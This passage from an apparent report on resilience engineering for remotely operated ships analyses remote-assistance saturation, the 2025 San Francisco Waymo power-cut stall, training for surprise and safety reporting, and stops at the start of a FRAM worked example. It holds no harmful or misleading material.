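Decompensation occurs when problems build up faster than people or machines can respond, until their capacity runs out. In one mechanical case, an autopilot corrected for a failing engine until it could correct no further. Fire commanders guard against this by keeping some crews in reserve. Because reinforcements take time to arrive, a commander who waits until they are certain to be needed calls for them too late.

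People can also work at cross-purposes, each adapting sensibly to a local problem while making matters worse overall. This happened with the V250, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels. The Dutch and Belgian operators had little experience of high-speed trains, so they left the design and construction to the manufacturer under a turnkey contract. This moved the risk away from them but also made it harder for them to see how the work was going. When the trains entered service on 9 December 2012, the operators ended the older service. By 17 January the trains had broken down repeatedly and one had lost a base plate because of ice, so the operators withdrew them all, with no service to fall back on.

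The last pattern is getting stuck in outdated behaviour, where people go on doing what worked before although conditions have changed. They find this hard to notice, since past success is normally a reason to continue.

### One hundred vehicles and four helpers

Remote helpers can quickly become saturated. Suppose 100 driverless vehicles share four helpers, and each request takes three minutes. Together the helpers can answer 80 requests an hour. On an ordinary day the vehicles send about 20 an hour, so the helpers are busy a quarter of the time. If the requests come at random, only about one in fifty arrives when all four helpers are occupied.

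Then the power fails and all 100 vehicles send a request at once. The helpers answer four requests at a time, and each takes three minutes, so the last four vehicles wait 72 minutes for a helper and 75 minutes for an answer. On average, a vehicle stands still for 39 minutes.

A manager who checks the average workload will barely notice the burst. Over 24 hours, the four helpers have 5,760 minutes between them, and ordinary requests take up 1,440, or 25 per cent. The burst adds 300 minutes, which raises the figure to 30 per cent. The average is misleading because a helper's idle time at four in the morning can't be used to help a vehicle that gets stuck at six in the evening.

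The real queue may be worse, because a vehicle that gets past one dark traffic signal soon reaches another. If each vehicle drives for twelve minutes before needing help again, it still gets help only once every 75 minutes and spends 63 of them stopped. The queue lasts as long as the power cut. To eliminate it, the company would need 20 helpers, sixteen more than it has, or software that could drive for 72 minutes between requests. Either would work only if the requests were evenly spaced.

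The order in which helpers answer requests also matters. If one of the last four vehicles in the queue is blocking an ambulance, helpers who answer requests in order will release it after 75 minutes, but they could release it in three minutes if they could see which request was urgent.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), cellular networks also failed. Waymo had prepared for dark signals by designing its cars to treat them as four-way stops, but the software sometimes first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that this is the safest choice.

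Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what followed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they sent remote staff a "concentrated spike" of requests for confirmation. The staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. As the power cut went on and city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

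The figure of 7,000 crossings does not show how many cars failed to cross. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted more than 1,500 Waymo cars that stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved at least two of them. One ambulance lost 40 minutes. Cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

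Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge of requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency workers. A fire crew that needed a car moved was therefore relying on a company that the same event had already overloaded. Like some of the emergency barriers at the container terminal, the hotline was affected by the event it was meant to help with.

Before Waymo had published its own explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their data links, or their software might have rejected advice from remote staff. There might also have been too many requests and a poor system for sorting them, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account supports this last explanation, at least on the number of requests, but doesn't rule out the others. Smith also noticed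 that some of the cars were blocking each other, so staff would have had to release them in the right order, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as a separate case.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The distinction is useful because each car did roughly what its designers intended. But the designers also chose when the software should request help, so management and software are harder to separate than Koopman's phrase suggests.

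All three of Woods and Branlat's patterns fit the event. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, which is decompensation. Each car stopped as a precaution, and together they blocked the streets. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller, and kept them because they had worked in smaller power cuts. An analyst who knows the outcome can make almost any event fit a list of patterns, so the match does not prove the theory. But the third pattern does point to a check Waymo could have made in advance, which was to recalculate its longest queue each time it added cars.

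### What changed afterwards

Waymo said in December that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the number of requests in the queue and is probably the most effective remedy for this event. By March the company had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a form of triage for urgent problems. The triage is more valuable in the long run because it should also help in emergencies other than power cuts.

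Outsiders can't easily judge whether these changes are enough. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents answer questions rather than watch the cars continuously, and the software may reject their advice. If 1,500 cars sent a three-minute request at once and all 70 agents could respond, the last answer would come after 66 minutes. The three minutes are a guess, because the length of a typical request isn't public. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or when the company would have more capacity.

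Waymo and six other companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey, but none revealed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulators would need to know that number, how long each request lasts, and the largest number of cars that one event could stop. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), called for regulation of how companies use remote staff.

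Similar events followed in 2026, with different causes. On the evening of 31 March, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis froze on roads in Wuhan, China. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reported that they did not pull over, and that some stopped in the middle lane of ring roads. Gioino (2026) reported that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. One passenger told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that calls to the help number on the car's screen kept disconnecting automatically while lorries sped past on both sides. The cars in Wuhan malfunctioned, so a bigger team of remote advisers might have made little difference. In both events, a large number of vehicles needed human help at the same time.

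Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July. A car waiting in a jam loses some capacity for manoeuvre every minute as its battery drains, and once the battery is flat, remote operators can't get the car moving by giving it advice.

The next large test in the city came on 18 November, when a storm flooded streets. This time Waymo followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell's (2026) *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* reported that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. Reducing the fleet early is what Woods means by adapting before saturation. In the example with four helpers, taking half the vehicles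 off the road would cut the longest wait from 75 minutes to 39. Because a flood and a power cut are different events, the smaller disruption in November doesn't show how much the changes since December had helped.

### Taking over a ship

Waymo's agents advise software that keeps driving, but a remote ship operator may have to take control of the ship, which requires a fuller understanding of the situation and probably takes longer.

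In the most relevant experiment, a 2024 simulator study by Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, the number of ships and the time available mattered more than the length of the quiet period beforehand. The theory of saturation predicts this, since an extra ship adds to the demands on an operator and a shorter deadline reduces the capacity to meet them. Experienced operators in Li and colleagues' two-vessel experiment took extra time, apparently out of caution, which would make any other ships needing help wait longer. If the helpers in the queue example took four minutes over each request, the last vehicle would wait 100 minutes instead of 75.

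Neither experiment gives a safe number of ships per operator. Their participants handled a few simulated ships for a short time, and the result of a simulated takeover depends on the scenario the researchers chose. *Resilient operation of manned and unmanned ships from ashore* (Baldau, Kitada and Fischer, 2019) made its simulation more realistic by placing remotely controlled ships among conventional ones in coastal waters under a vessel traffic service. This matters because the crews of conventional ships react to what the operator does and may misread an uncrewed ship that hesitates. More recent work, such as the 2026 study by Jose and colleagues, has moved towards testing displays, and its participants did not have to rescue several ships at once.

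Aviation has more experience of takeovers that go wrong. Woods's 2025 presentation summarises Rayo and colleagues' reanalysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Crews who had difficulty managing the automation could end up with "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". Automated systems sometimes counteracted what the crew was trying to do. They also compensated for each other's faults until the aircraft was in an unusual state, which made recovery harder for the pilots who had to take over. Because the cases were chosen for having gone wrong, they can't show how often this happens, but they do show that pilots may have to take over in a much worse situation than the one in which the trouble started.

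On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and a relatively inexperienced pilot suddenly had to fly by hand at night with confusing instruments. The aircraft crashed within minutes, killing all 228 people on board. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe uses the accident to argue that a ship's software should always have a plan and carry it out unless the operator overrules it. Operators should get decisions that they can make over the next one to ten minutes, and the software should handle anything faster itself.

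Porathe also criticises the MUNIN project's plan for a ship to stop whenever it lost its data link. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, the ship might as well keep going for a while. In the English Channel it should first leave the traffic lane, then hold position or anchor, and broadcast a warning by radio. Smith argues similarly that a car that waits for remote help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has not really reached a safe fallback and arguably belongs at SAE level 3 instead of level 4.

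While the link to the ship is down, the operator could watch a copy of the ship's software running on land. The copy would start from the same information and so should make the same decisions, giving the operator a rough idea of where the ship is and what it is doing. It would soon be out of date if, for example, a yacht changed course after the link failed. Porathe proposed this in a desk study during the pandemic, without testing it with operators, and acknowledged that no software will have a plan for every surprise.

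### How many ships for one operator?

MUNIN's figure of up to six ships per operator applied "during relaxed conditions", according to Porathe, who took part in the project. That condition matters more than the number. If each ship needed ten minutes of the operator's time once a day, six ships would take one hour in 24, and six would seem too few for one operator.

Suppose a storm gives all six ships trouble at once, and each can run without the operator for twelve minutes. The operator attends to the first immediately and reaches the second after ten minutes. The third would have to wait twenty, so it and the remaining three go into their fallback states. If they are far out at sea, where they can slow down and head into the waves, the company loses some time. If they are in a narrow fairway, four stopped ships may get in the way of each other and other traffic.

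The ratio of ships to operators therefore means little unless we also know how many ships can get into trouble at once and how long each can wait. Six ships in different oceans share no weather or traffic, so their problems will usually arise one at a time. But they may run the same software and use the same satellite link, and the Wuhan taxis show that a whole fleet can stop within moments. A faulty update could affect all six ships at once, however far apart they are.

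A second crew can take over some of the ships, as in the Norwegian projects that Krogness describes. That crew needs time to understand each ship, so somebody has to decide early enough that the first crew needs help. The company could set a rule, such as calling the second crew as soon as two ships have problems. The rule would cause some unnecessary calls, which fire commanders also accept when they send for reinforcements early. But operators would not have to judge whether they are overloaded, a judgment that Woods's theory gives good reason to distrust.

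### Nobody on board

Stopping gives a remote operator time, but some emergencies get worse while the ship is standing still. In 2017 Krzysztof Wróbel, Jakub Montewka and Pentti Kujala studied 100 accident reports to assess how each accident might have gone without a crew aboard. They concluded that collisions and groundings would probably become less frequent, but that accidents such as fires and structural failures could do much more damage because nobody would be there to limit it.

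Their conclusion rested on their own judgement of how ships that did not yet exist would have behaved, and on accident reports, which may give crews too little credit. When an engineer smells burning and switches off a pump, there is usually no accident and so no report. But an uncrewed ship puts no crew at risk. Having people on board did not save the car carrier *Felicity Ace* when its cargo caught fire near the Azores in February 2022. The fire endangered all 22 of them and forced them to abandon ship, and the ship sank about two weeks later.

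Events since 2017 support the concern about repairs more clearly. On *Viking Sky*, engineers got the generators running again when the ship was about its own length from the rocks. In San Francisco, people had to travel to at least 63 driverless cars that a driver on board could have driven away. Reaching a drifting ship in a storm would require a tug or a helicopter and could take hours.

The usual substitute for a crew is spare equipment. Koo and Utne (2025), in *Adapting High Reliability Management Framework for Enhancing Resilience in Autonomous Ships*, reviewed 15 articles on remotely operated ships and found a recommendation for redundant and reliable systems in five of them. Redundancy works well when one machine breaks down, but less well when all the machines share a problem, as *Viking Sky*'s generators did when their oil was low in heavy seas. Asplund and Ulfvengren explain the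 difficulty in general terms using the law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory. It states that to control something, a person needs at least as many possible responses as it has ways of going wrong. A crew can improvise with a hose, some timber and a spanner, while a remote operator can use only the valves and motors that a designer connected to the console.

Designers could help the operator respond to unforeseen emergencies by providing remote control of more of the ship than the foreseen ones require, for example every important valve. They can also remove some hazards, such as galley fires, by building the ship without a galley. Neither measure replaces a person on board who can open a panel and look inside. The owner of an uncrewed ship therefore needs to know how long it can withstand a fire, a leak or drifting without a repair team, and should sail it only where a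 team can arrive within that time.

### Four modes of keeping a service running

Koo and Utne mainly aim to help remote operation centres adjust as conditions change. They adapt high reliability management, a framework that Emery Roe and Paul Schulman developed by studying people who keep essential services such as electricity running. The framework has four modes of working, which differ in how fast conditions are changing (volatility) and how many options operators still have. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

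| Mode | Volatility | Options | Main risk | Example at the fjord company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-case | Low | Many | Complacency and inattention | A quiet night, with a colleague free to help |
| Just-in-time | High | Many | Misjudgement, with too many variables to weigh | Fog and heavy traffic, but the ships can still slow down, turn or anchor |
| Just-for-now | High | Few | Little room to manoeuvre, and errors that lead to more errors | A ship drifts without power, and the nearest tug is an hour away |
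| Just-this-way | Low | Few | Failure to follow the required commands | The centre has ordered every ship to anchor, and operators work through a checklist |

Hollnagel's control modes depend largely on how much time operators think they have. The modes described here also depend on what operators can still do in that time, since an operator with thirty seconds may have three good options while another with half an hour has none.

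The San Francisco power cut can illustrate these modes, although Koo and Utne do not discuss it. On Saturday morning Waymo was in the just-in-case mode. As the signals went dark, it was working just-in-time, because it still had options such as sending cars home early or moving staff to the most urgent requests. Once cars were blocking the streets and each other, it had few options left and was working just-for-now, dealing with one blockage after another. It moved to just-this-way when it paused the service and ordered the fleet to park, giving up the taxi service for a while in return for a calmer situation. The order would have worked better an hour or two earlier, when more of the cars could still move.

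The most useful lesson for a control room is to track each ship's remaining options as well as its alarms. When a ship passes the last safe anchorage before a narrow strait, its operator loses an option, even though the displays do not change. If the control room keeps a list of the options left for each ship, the supervisor can call for help while a helper can still do something.

To work out what operators need in each mode, Koo and Utne searched a database in November 2024 and found 33 articles. They set aside the conference papers and drew 16 "resilience characteristics" from the remaining 15 articles. They assigned better awareness of the situation to every mode except just-this-way, and emergency management systems to just-for-now. The assignments are reasonable but rest on the researchers' judgement, and some are open to question. In just-this-way, for example, an operator following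 a checklist still needs to know what is happening to notice if it is the wrong checklist. Redundant equipment and systems to support recovery are among the 16 characteristics but are not assigned to any mode, although a crewless ship that has lost power would need both.

Learning is also missing from the sixteen characteristics. Koo and Utne suggest that it may be implicit in others, such as training, or that the articles focused on immediate needs. They leave consulting experts and studying how the characteristics work together in a real disruption to later research, so nobody yet knows whether the framework improves operators' decisions. Researchers could test this with a simulated shift that starts quietly and then removes options one by one, comparing how early operators ask for help with and without a display of their remaining options.

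## Learning from ordinary work and training for surprise

Koo and Utne left learning off their list of what a control room needs, but a centre that doesn't learn will face next winter's storms with the same screens, rules and staffing. In resilience engineering, an organisation learns when it changes how it works in response to events, including those in which nothing went wrong.

Suppose an operator slows the fjord ship to five knots in fog, earlier than the voyage plan requires, and the crossing goes smoothly. The ship's computers store the speed, so the company has data. The operator learns that slowing early helped, but the company will lose that knowledge when the operator retires. The company itself learns only if someone asks why the crossing went well and then changes the planned speed or tells the other operators.

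Accident investigation starts from harm and works backwards to its causes. It can lead to learning, but accidents are rare, and a successful recovery may prompt no investigation. After the Lion Air 737 MAX's last safe flight, the captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned the faulty instrument readings but not the shaking control column or the switches that had solved the problem, so the next crew had to look for a solution themselves.

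Shipping companies seem to learn mainly from failures. Olsson and Praetorius (2021), in *Learning from the Positive*, interviewed ten people in Swedish shipping, five ashore and five on board. Companies used statistics on the past year's incidents and accidents to set the safety focus for the year ahead. If reports showed that crews weren't following a routine, the company changed the routine or took steps to enforce it. Ten interviews are too few to represent the industry. Still, a company that works this way will learn less as its accidents become rarer.

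### Watching flights that go well

American Airlines has tried to learn from ordinary flights through its Learning and Improvement Team, which began work in 2018. Specially trained pilots sit in the cockpit and record what the crew does to keep the flight running well. *Applying Lessons from Safety-II Proof of Concept in Line Operational Safety Audit* (Zubowski, 2022) reports that observers at first wrote narratives about crews chosen for their high performance. The team found the narratives hard to analyse and replaced them with a coded spreadsheet, which went through at least six versions.

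Suppose air traffic control changes the runway late in a descent, and the first officer, who is monitoring while the captain flies, suggests slowing down to gain time. The observer describes this in a few sentences, then codes the phase of flight, the pressure on the crew (here, air traffic control), who acted first, and the specific behaviour, which the team calls a "proficiency". The 27 proficiencies are grouped under four headings: learn, plan, adapt and coordinate. Kwasny and Kerrick (2021), in *AA Learning and Improvement Team (LIT)*, list discussing what happened and applying an earlier lesson among the "learn" proficiencies. If one action leads to another, such as a new briefing for the changed runway, the observer links the two.

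American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021) reports on 2,052 coded actions from 100 flights over ten months. About half were coordination and only 7 per cent were learning, although the team notes that learning is hard to see from the back of a cockpit. In 58 per cent of cases, the observer recorded no outside pressure. Crews often thought ahead before anything had gone wrong, which a system that records only problems would miss.

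Observers recorded more of these behaviours when the captain was flying and the first officer monitoring than the other way round. Yet when the team surveyed 102 pilots, 38 per cent said the crew performed better when they themselves were monitoring, and only 14 per cent said it performed better when they were flying. Captains were especially likely to favour monitoring. Part of the observed difference comes from the coding, because the airline counts the captain as the pilot flying during all ground operations, where observers recorded over 44 per cent of the actions. The difference became smaller when the team left out the ground phases.

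The coding was also uncertain. In a test on two written reports, all four observers chose the same heading 48 per cent of the time and the same proficiency 27 per cent of the time. American Airlines considers this level of agreement surprisingly high, since two of the observers were new, but it is too low to support fine comparisons among 27 behaviours. The team later wrote a codebook and formally trained its new observers, after which about 15 per cent of codes needed correcting. It had also learned that observers accustomed to recording errors needed about six months to start noticing what went well, so it recruited new observers without that background.

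By September 2021 the airline was giving examples from the flights to its check airmen, the senior pilots who train and test others. It was also using the material in its human factors courses and captain training, and publishing pilots' accounts in its safety magazine. These changes count as learning. The team asked itself, "How has this data allowed AA to make changes that enhance safety?", but it did not measure whether the changes made flying safer.

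Accidents are too rare to answer that question from 100 flights. The airline could instead use the same simulator scenario to compare crews who had trained with the new examples and crews who had not. Without such a test, nobody knows whether a behaviour observers often see on good flights is helpful, harmless or occasionally dangerous. A crew can take a shortcut and still land safely, which is one reason Nancy Leveson objects to relying on successful outcomes for lessons.

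Other organisations have had similar difficulty showing results. In *Assessing Resilience and Human Variability Within Aviation Safety*, Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues (2024) recommend that the US Federal Aviation Administration learn from successful operations too, but acknowledge that a literature review found few applications with an immediate positive effect in government or industry.

### Half an hour at the end of the shift

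Rail signallers do work closer to that of a remote ship operator. They follow trains on screens while software carries out most of the plan, and they step in when the plan fails. In *Measuring workload weak resilience signals at a rail control post* (2014), Siegel and Schraagen compared signallers' own sense of their workload with a measure calculated from the control system. A mismatch was a "weak resilience signal", which calls for a closer look but no immediate action. In one case, it led the signallers to an obstacle in how they handled shunting. In *Team reflection makes resilience-related knowledge explicit through collaborative sensemaking* (2017), they observed a team discussing changes in train punctuality after each shift for a week.

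Their fullest study took place at the Dutch control post in Alkmaar, which handles about a thousand train routes a day. In *Beyond procedures* (2017), Siegel and Schraagen describe a large screen that compared each shift with an earlier period on punctuality, workload and safety. The software measured workload using the number of trains, changes to the plan, typed commands and phone calls. Signallers also rated their own workload from 1 to 9 every five minutes. The software measured safety by counting trains that approached red signals. Trains pass red signals too rarely to discuss every day, with less than one case a month for each Dutch control post in 2014.

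The day shifts had four signaller workstations and a team leader, but the researchers do not state how many signallers took part in total. The teams held one discussion without the screen on a Thursday, then used the screen from Monday to Friday of the following week. In the first discussion they relied on memory, talked only about train logistics and never mentioned workload or safety. The first recorded discussion with the screen was no deeper. One participant asked, "Do we gain anything personal from this process?"

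By Thursday the signallers had noticed that the same train was late again and decided to report it to the planning department. On Friday they compared three ways of updating the plan after a delay. They also discussed "high green", which only some of them used. It means setting the signals so that a train can brake later as it enters a station and lose less time. The team thought the discussions were useful, but "only if something is done with the things we say".

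A near-accident on the Monday morning gave the researchers an unplanned comparison. In dense fog, a trainee driver passed a signal whose red lamp had failed. While dealing with this, a signaller who had worked independently for six months allowed two trains onto the same track from opposite directions. One driver saw the other train through the fog and stopped in time. A colleague had called in sick at five that morning, so the signaller was covering a larger area than usual for the rush hour. The timetable also allowed a bridge to open when the first train was due. Signallers had warned that this conflict could cause delays.

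That afternoon the screen correctly showed which workstation had the heaviest workload. But the signaller who had worked there had been sent home, and nobody else knew the details, so the team barely discussed the most important event of the week. To learn from such events, a company should make sure that the person who handled them can join the discussion, perhaps a day later.

Siegel and Schraagen found that the week's discussion topics fell into much the same categories as the causes of the near-accident. They concluded that the conditions behind accidents are present on ordinary days, when people can still discuss them. That is plausible, but the researchers assigned the categories themselves, and headings such as "procedures" and "work conditions" would fit almost anything that happens on a railway.

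The study also can't separate the effect of the screen from that of practice, because the only session without the screen came first. On the first day 80 per cent of the workload ratings were 1, compared with an average of 59 per cent for the rest of the week. The signallers may have become more involved, or they may have had busier shifts. The University of Twente announced in *Risk reduction of train accidents through daily after-work team reflection* that such meetings would reduce the risk of accidents and near-accidents, but the Alkmaar study did not measure that risk. The researchers wanted a longer study that would follow what the organisation did with the signallers' suggestions.

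### Training for surprise

Ordinary work can't prepare people for events it never includes, so they have to practise handling those in a simulator. Researchers distinguish surprise from startle. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, the events meant to startle pilots were sudden, loud or immediately threatening, while those meant to surprise them were rare, unfamiliar or hard to explain. A remote operator is more likely to be surprised than startled, because a ship behaving oddly on a screen doesn't make a sudden loud noise in the control room.

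Pilots have traditionally practised a fixed set of emergencies, often knowing which one is coming. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested how well this prepares them by giving airline pilots familiar emergencies in a simulator, some presented as in training and others unexpectedly. The pilots responded well when the emergencies were presented as in training, but less appropriately and less consistently when they were unexpected. Passing a predictable test may therefore show only that a pilot can handle an emergency when expecting it.

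In a 2018 study, Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested whether unpredictable training helps airline pilots handle surprise. Two groups practised flying a simulated aircraft that had become difficult to control. One group met varied problems without knowing what was coming, while the other followed a predictable programme. Both groups then faced a new problem by surprise, and the group with unpredictable training performed better. This improvement was measured in a simulator with a small sample, and the study does not show how long it lasts. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites Landman's work in support of varied and unexpected scenarios, and suggests that they could also weaken the startle response.

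Since October 2016, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's material on crew resource management (training in teamwork and decision-making) for airline crews has included "resilience development" as well as surprise and startle. The resilience element covers mental flexibility, such as recognising that a decision needs to change, and adapting one's performance to the situation. Airlines must therefore teach the subject, but they can meet the requirements with a classroom session that leaves crews no better at handling an unfamiliar failure.

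In shipping, Aud Wahl and colleagues (2020) studied simulator training for experienced officers on shuttle tankers, which load oil from offshore fields. These ships use dynamic positioning, in which computers control the thrusters to hold the ship in place. Zubowski reports that the officers followed set procedures for approaching and connecting to the offshore unit, but also practised coping with small errors and changes in wind and waves. They shared what they knew and became more confident operating the system.

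Greater confidence can help an officer act promptly, but it can also discourage them from calling for help, and it is not evidence of greater skill. Griffioen and colleagues (2021) added resilience ideas to crew resource management training for student officers in Rotterdam. Herrera and colleagues, who cite both projects, conclude that maritime work on resilience seldom provides empirical data. The evidence that such training improves performance is therefore much stronger for pilots than for ships' officers, and even for pilots it comes from a few small experiments.

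A remote operation centre could run its own version of Landman's experiment. Two groups of operators would get the same number of simulator hours, one with announced faults and the other with varied, unannounced ones. Some months later, each operator would face a fault that neither group had practised, while a second ship also needed attention. The trainers could measure how long the operators took to notice the problem, whether they found a safe response and how early they asked for help. Asking operators whether they enjoyed the course would help improve it, but their answers should not count as a safety result.

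### What ships can learn from other transport

Companies can also learn from other industries without waiting for their own accidents. *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, written by Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues in about 2021, compares automation at sea, in the air, on rail and on the road. Several of its figures are now out of date.

Drones are probably the closest comparison for remotely operated ships. Hoem and colleagues cite a 2013 study of large American drones that found 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with one for aircraft with pilots on board. Badly designed controls and displays in the ground stations were among the main causes. The rate comes from an early generation of drones and shouldn't be applied to ships, but it is a reason not to assume that a vehicle stays equally safe when its crew moves to the ground.

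Driverless metros have had a very good safety record, which Hoem and colleagues link to their isolated tracks and platform barriers. Their figure of 674 kilometres for the total length of such lines dates from 2013. The total had passed 1,000 kilometres by 2018, and Riyadh began opening a driverless network of about 176 kilometres in December 2024. To improve reliability, Singapore put staff back on most of its driverless trains in 2018, because a driver on board could assess a fault at once and, if necessary, use the train to push a disabled one out of the way. A shipping company could likewise keep a small crew on routes where a breakdown would block other traffic, even if the software navigates safely without them.

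For cars, the comparison relies on Google's early test fleet, which had three police-reportable accidents in 2.2 million kilometres up to the end of 2015. This was a third of the rate for human drivers in the area, but one more accident would have raised the fleet's rate considerably. By January 2025 Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven about 91 million kilometres without anyone at the wheel. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, found substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. The evidence is less favourable for cars whose drivers must supervise them. Hoem and colleagues knew of three fatal accidents with such cars, but by April 2024 the American road safety regulator had linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot.

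In the early tests, 19 of the 21 accidents reported in 2017 involving these cars were rear-end collisions at junctions with traffic lights. The researchers explain that human drivers misread what the automated cars would do, for example by not expecting them to stop at a yellow light. An autonomous ship could cause the same kind of misunderstanding if it gives way under the collision rules when local ferry captains expect it to carry on. Its designers should therefore study both the rules and how local crews actually behave.

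The 21 automated trolleys at St. Olav's Hospital in Trondheim had 100 to 130 reported minor incidents a year, mostly small crashes with objects left in their way. On the nearby fjord, a small experimental ferry ran into the harbour when its positioning system dropped out. In early 2021 nobody was systematically collecting data on such failures, and the Norwegian Maritime Authority did not require it. Without comparable records, no one can tell whether the trolleys were less safe than the ferry or just better documented.

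### Successes that leave no record

Better accident reports would still miss most of what operators do for safety. *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management, Resilience, and Learning* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) cites a 2013 finding that pilots intervene in about 20 per cent of flights to deal with malfunctions or other unplanned conditions. Nearly all of these flights land safely, and many of the interventions are too routine for anyone to report.

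Suppose the fjord ship makes 2,000 crossings in a year, 200 of them in fog. Operators intervene in 60 of the foggy crossings (30 per cent) and 40 of the 1,800 clear ones (about 2 per cent), so the ship depends on them much more in fog. Two interventions come too late and the ship bumps a quay, both times in clear weather. A manager who reads only the two incident reports will conclude that fog is not a problem. If the manager then gives each operator a second ship, there may be an accident in the next foggy month.

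Corrections made by software can also go unnoticed. An automated ship may switch to a backup sensor or reject a false radar echo and still arrive on time. Its computers may record every step, but the company learns nothing from the log if no one reads it. The MASS Code's minimum of thirty days for keeping such data is long enough to investigate a collision but too short to compare one winter with the next. A company could keep a short summary for longer, with counts of interventions, sensor disagreements and occasions when the ship came close to its limits.

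The counts would need careful interpretation, because some interventions are unnecessary and a few make matters worse. The company could replay a sample of them in a simulator to estimate what the software would have done if the operator had waited. It should also avoid ranking staff by the counts, since operators who think each intervention will be held against them may hesitate when one is needed.

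Coville and colleagues suggest that voluntary safety reports should also record what went right, including which safeguards worked and what people did to stop a hazard from developing. In their example, from Austin, Texas, in February 2023, a controller cleared a cargo aircraft to land in fog on a runway from which a passenger jet was about to take off. The cargo crew realised the danger and broke off their landing. The researchers want airlines to use such recoveries in training, so that other crews know what to look for. This incident received attention because the aircraft came so close to colliding. If the crew had acted a minute earlier, their response would have been better, but the incident might have passed as an ordinary missed approach.

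Reporting rules for automated vehicles still concentrate on harm. The United States has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars since 2021. The version of the order that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report the more serious ones, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. The order does not cover a car that stops in a traffic lane until a remote worker helps it, because the car has not crashed. California proposed in 2025 that companies also report when their cars become immobilised. This would cover events like the San Francisco power cut, but not the many requests that remote staff answer in time. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame.

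Shipping has no equivalent system designed for reporting crashes that involve automation. Under international rules, the country whose flag a ship flies must investigate very serious casualties, such as a death or the total loss of the ship. The International Safety Management Code, which applies to most cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, also requires procedures for reporting accidents, hazardous situations and departures from the safety system to the company. "Hazardous situations" is broad enough to include a near miss in which an operator prevented an accident, but the operator has to recognise it as one and take the time to write it down. An operator who slows the ship early in fog probably won't report it. A remote operation centre could make reporting easier by having software list each shift's interventions and asking the operator to spend five minutes explaining the two or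 three that mattered most.

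## Methods for modelling and scoring resilience

After a winter of such reports, a company knows where its operators stepped in, but not how their tasks depend on one another or whether the centre could cope if several things went a little wrong at once. Resilience engineers use two main methods to find out. Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to map the work that people and machines do. Members of an organisation use the Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) to score their organisation on the four abilities. Norwegian designers also use CRIOP to check control rooms.

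### How to build a FRAM model

Hollnagel introduced FRAM in 2004 and published a full guide to it in 2012. An analyst drawing a bow-tie starts from an unwanted event, but a FRAM analyst starts from ordinary work and divides it into functions. A function is something that a person, machine or organisation does to get the work done, such as sending a camera picture. It has up to six aspects:

- Input: what starts the function, or what it transforms.
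- Output: what the function produces.
- Precondition: what must be true before the function can begin.
- Resource: what the function needs or uses up while it runs.
- Time: deadlines and other time limits.
- Control: what regulates the function, such as a procedure or a supervisor.

The output of one function can serve as any of the other five aspects of another function. Analysts call this link a coupling. On a FRAM diagram, each function is a hexagon with one aspect at each corner, and lines from the corners of one hexagon to those of another show the couplings.

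After describing the functions, the analyst considers how the output of each one can vary, usually in words rather than numbers. An output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. The analyst then picks a set of conditions, such as a winter night with a weak data link, and follows the variations along the couplings to see where they combine. Finally, the analyst proposes ways to monitor, reduce or remove the troublesome variations.

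FRAM analysts study variation closely because they think success and failure have the same source. Praetorius explains that time, staff and money are often short, so people adjust their work to the conditions, though only approximately. These adjustments usually keep the work going, but occasionally several reinforce one another and have an effect out of proportion to any one of them. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, after the effect in physics where small, well-timed pushes can send a swing high.

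### A takeover in four functions

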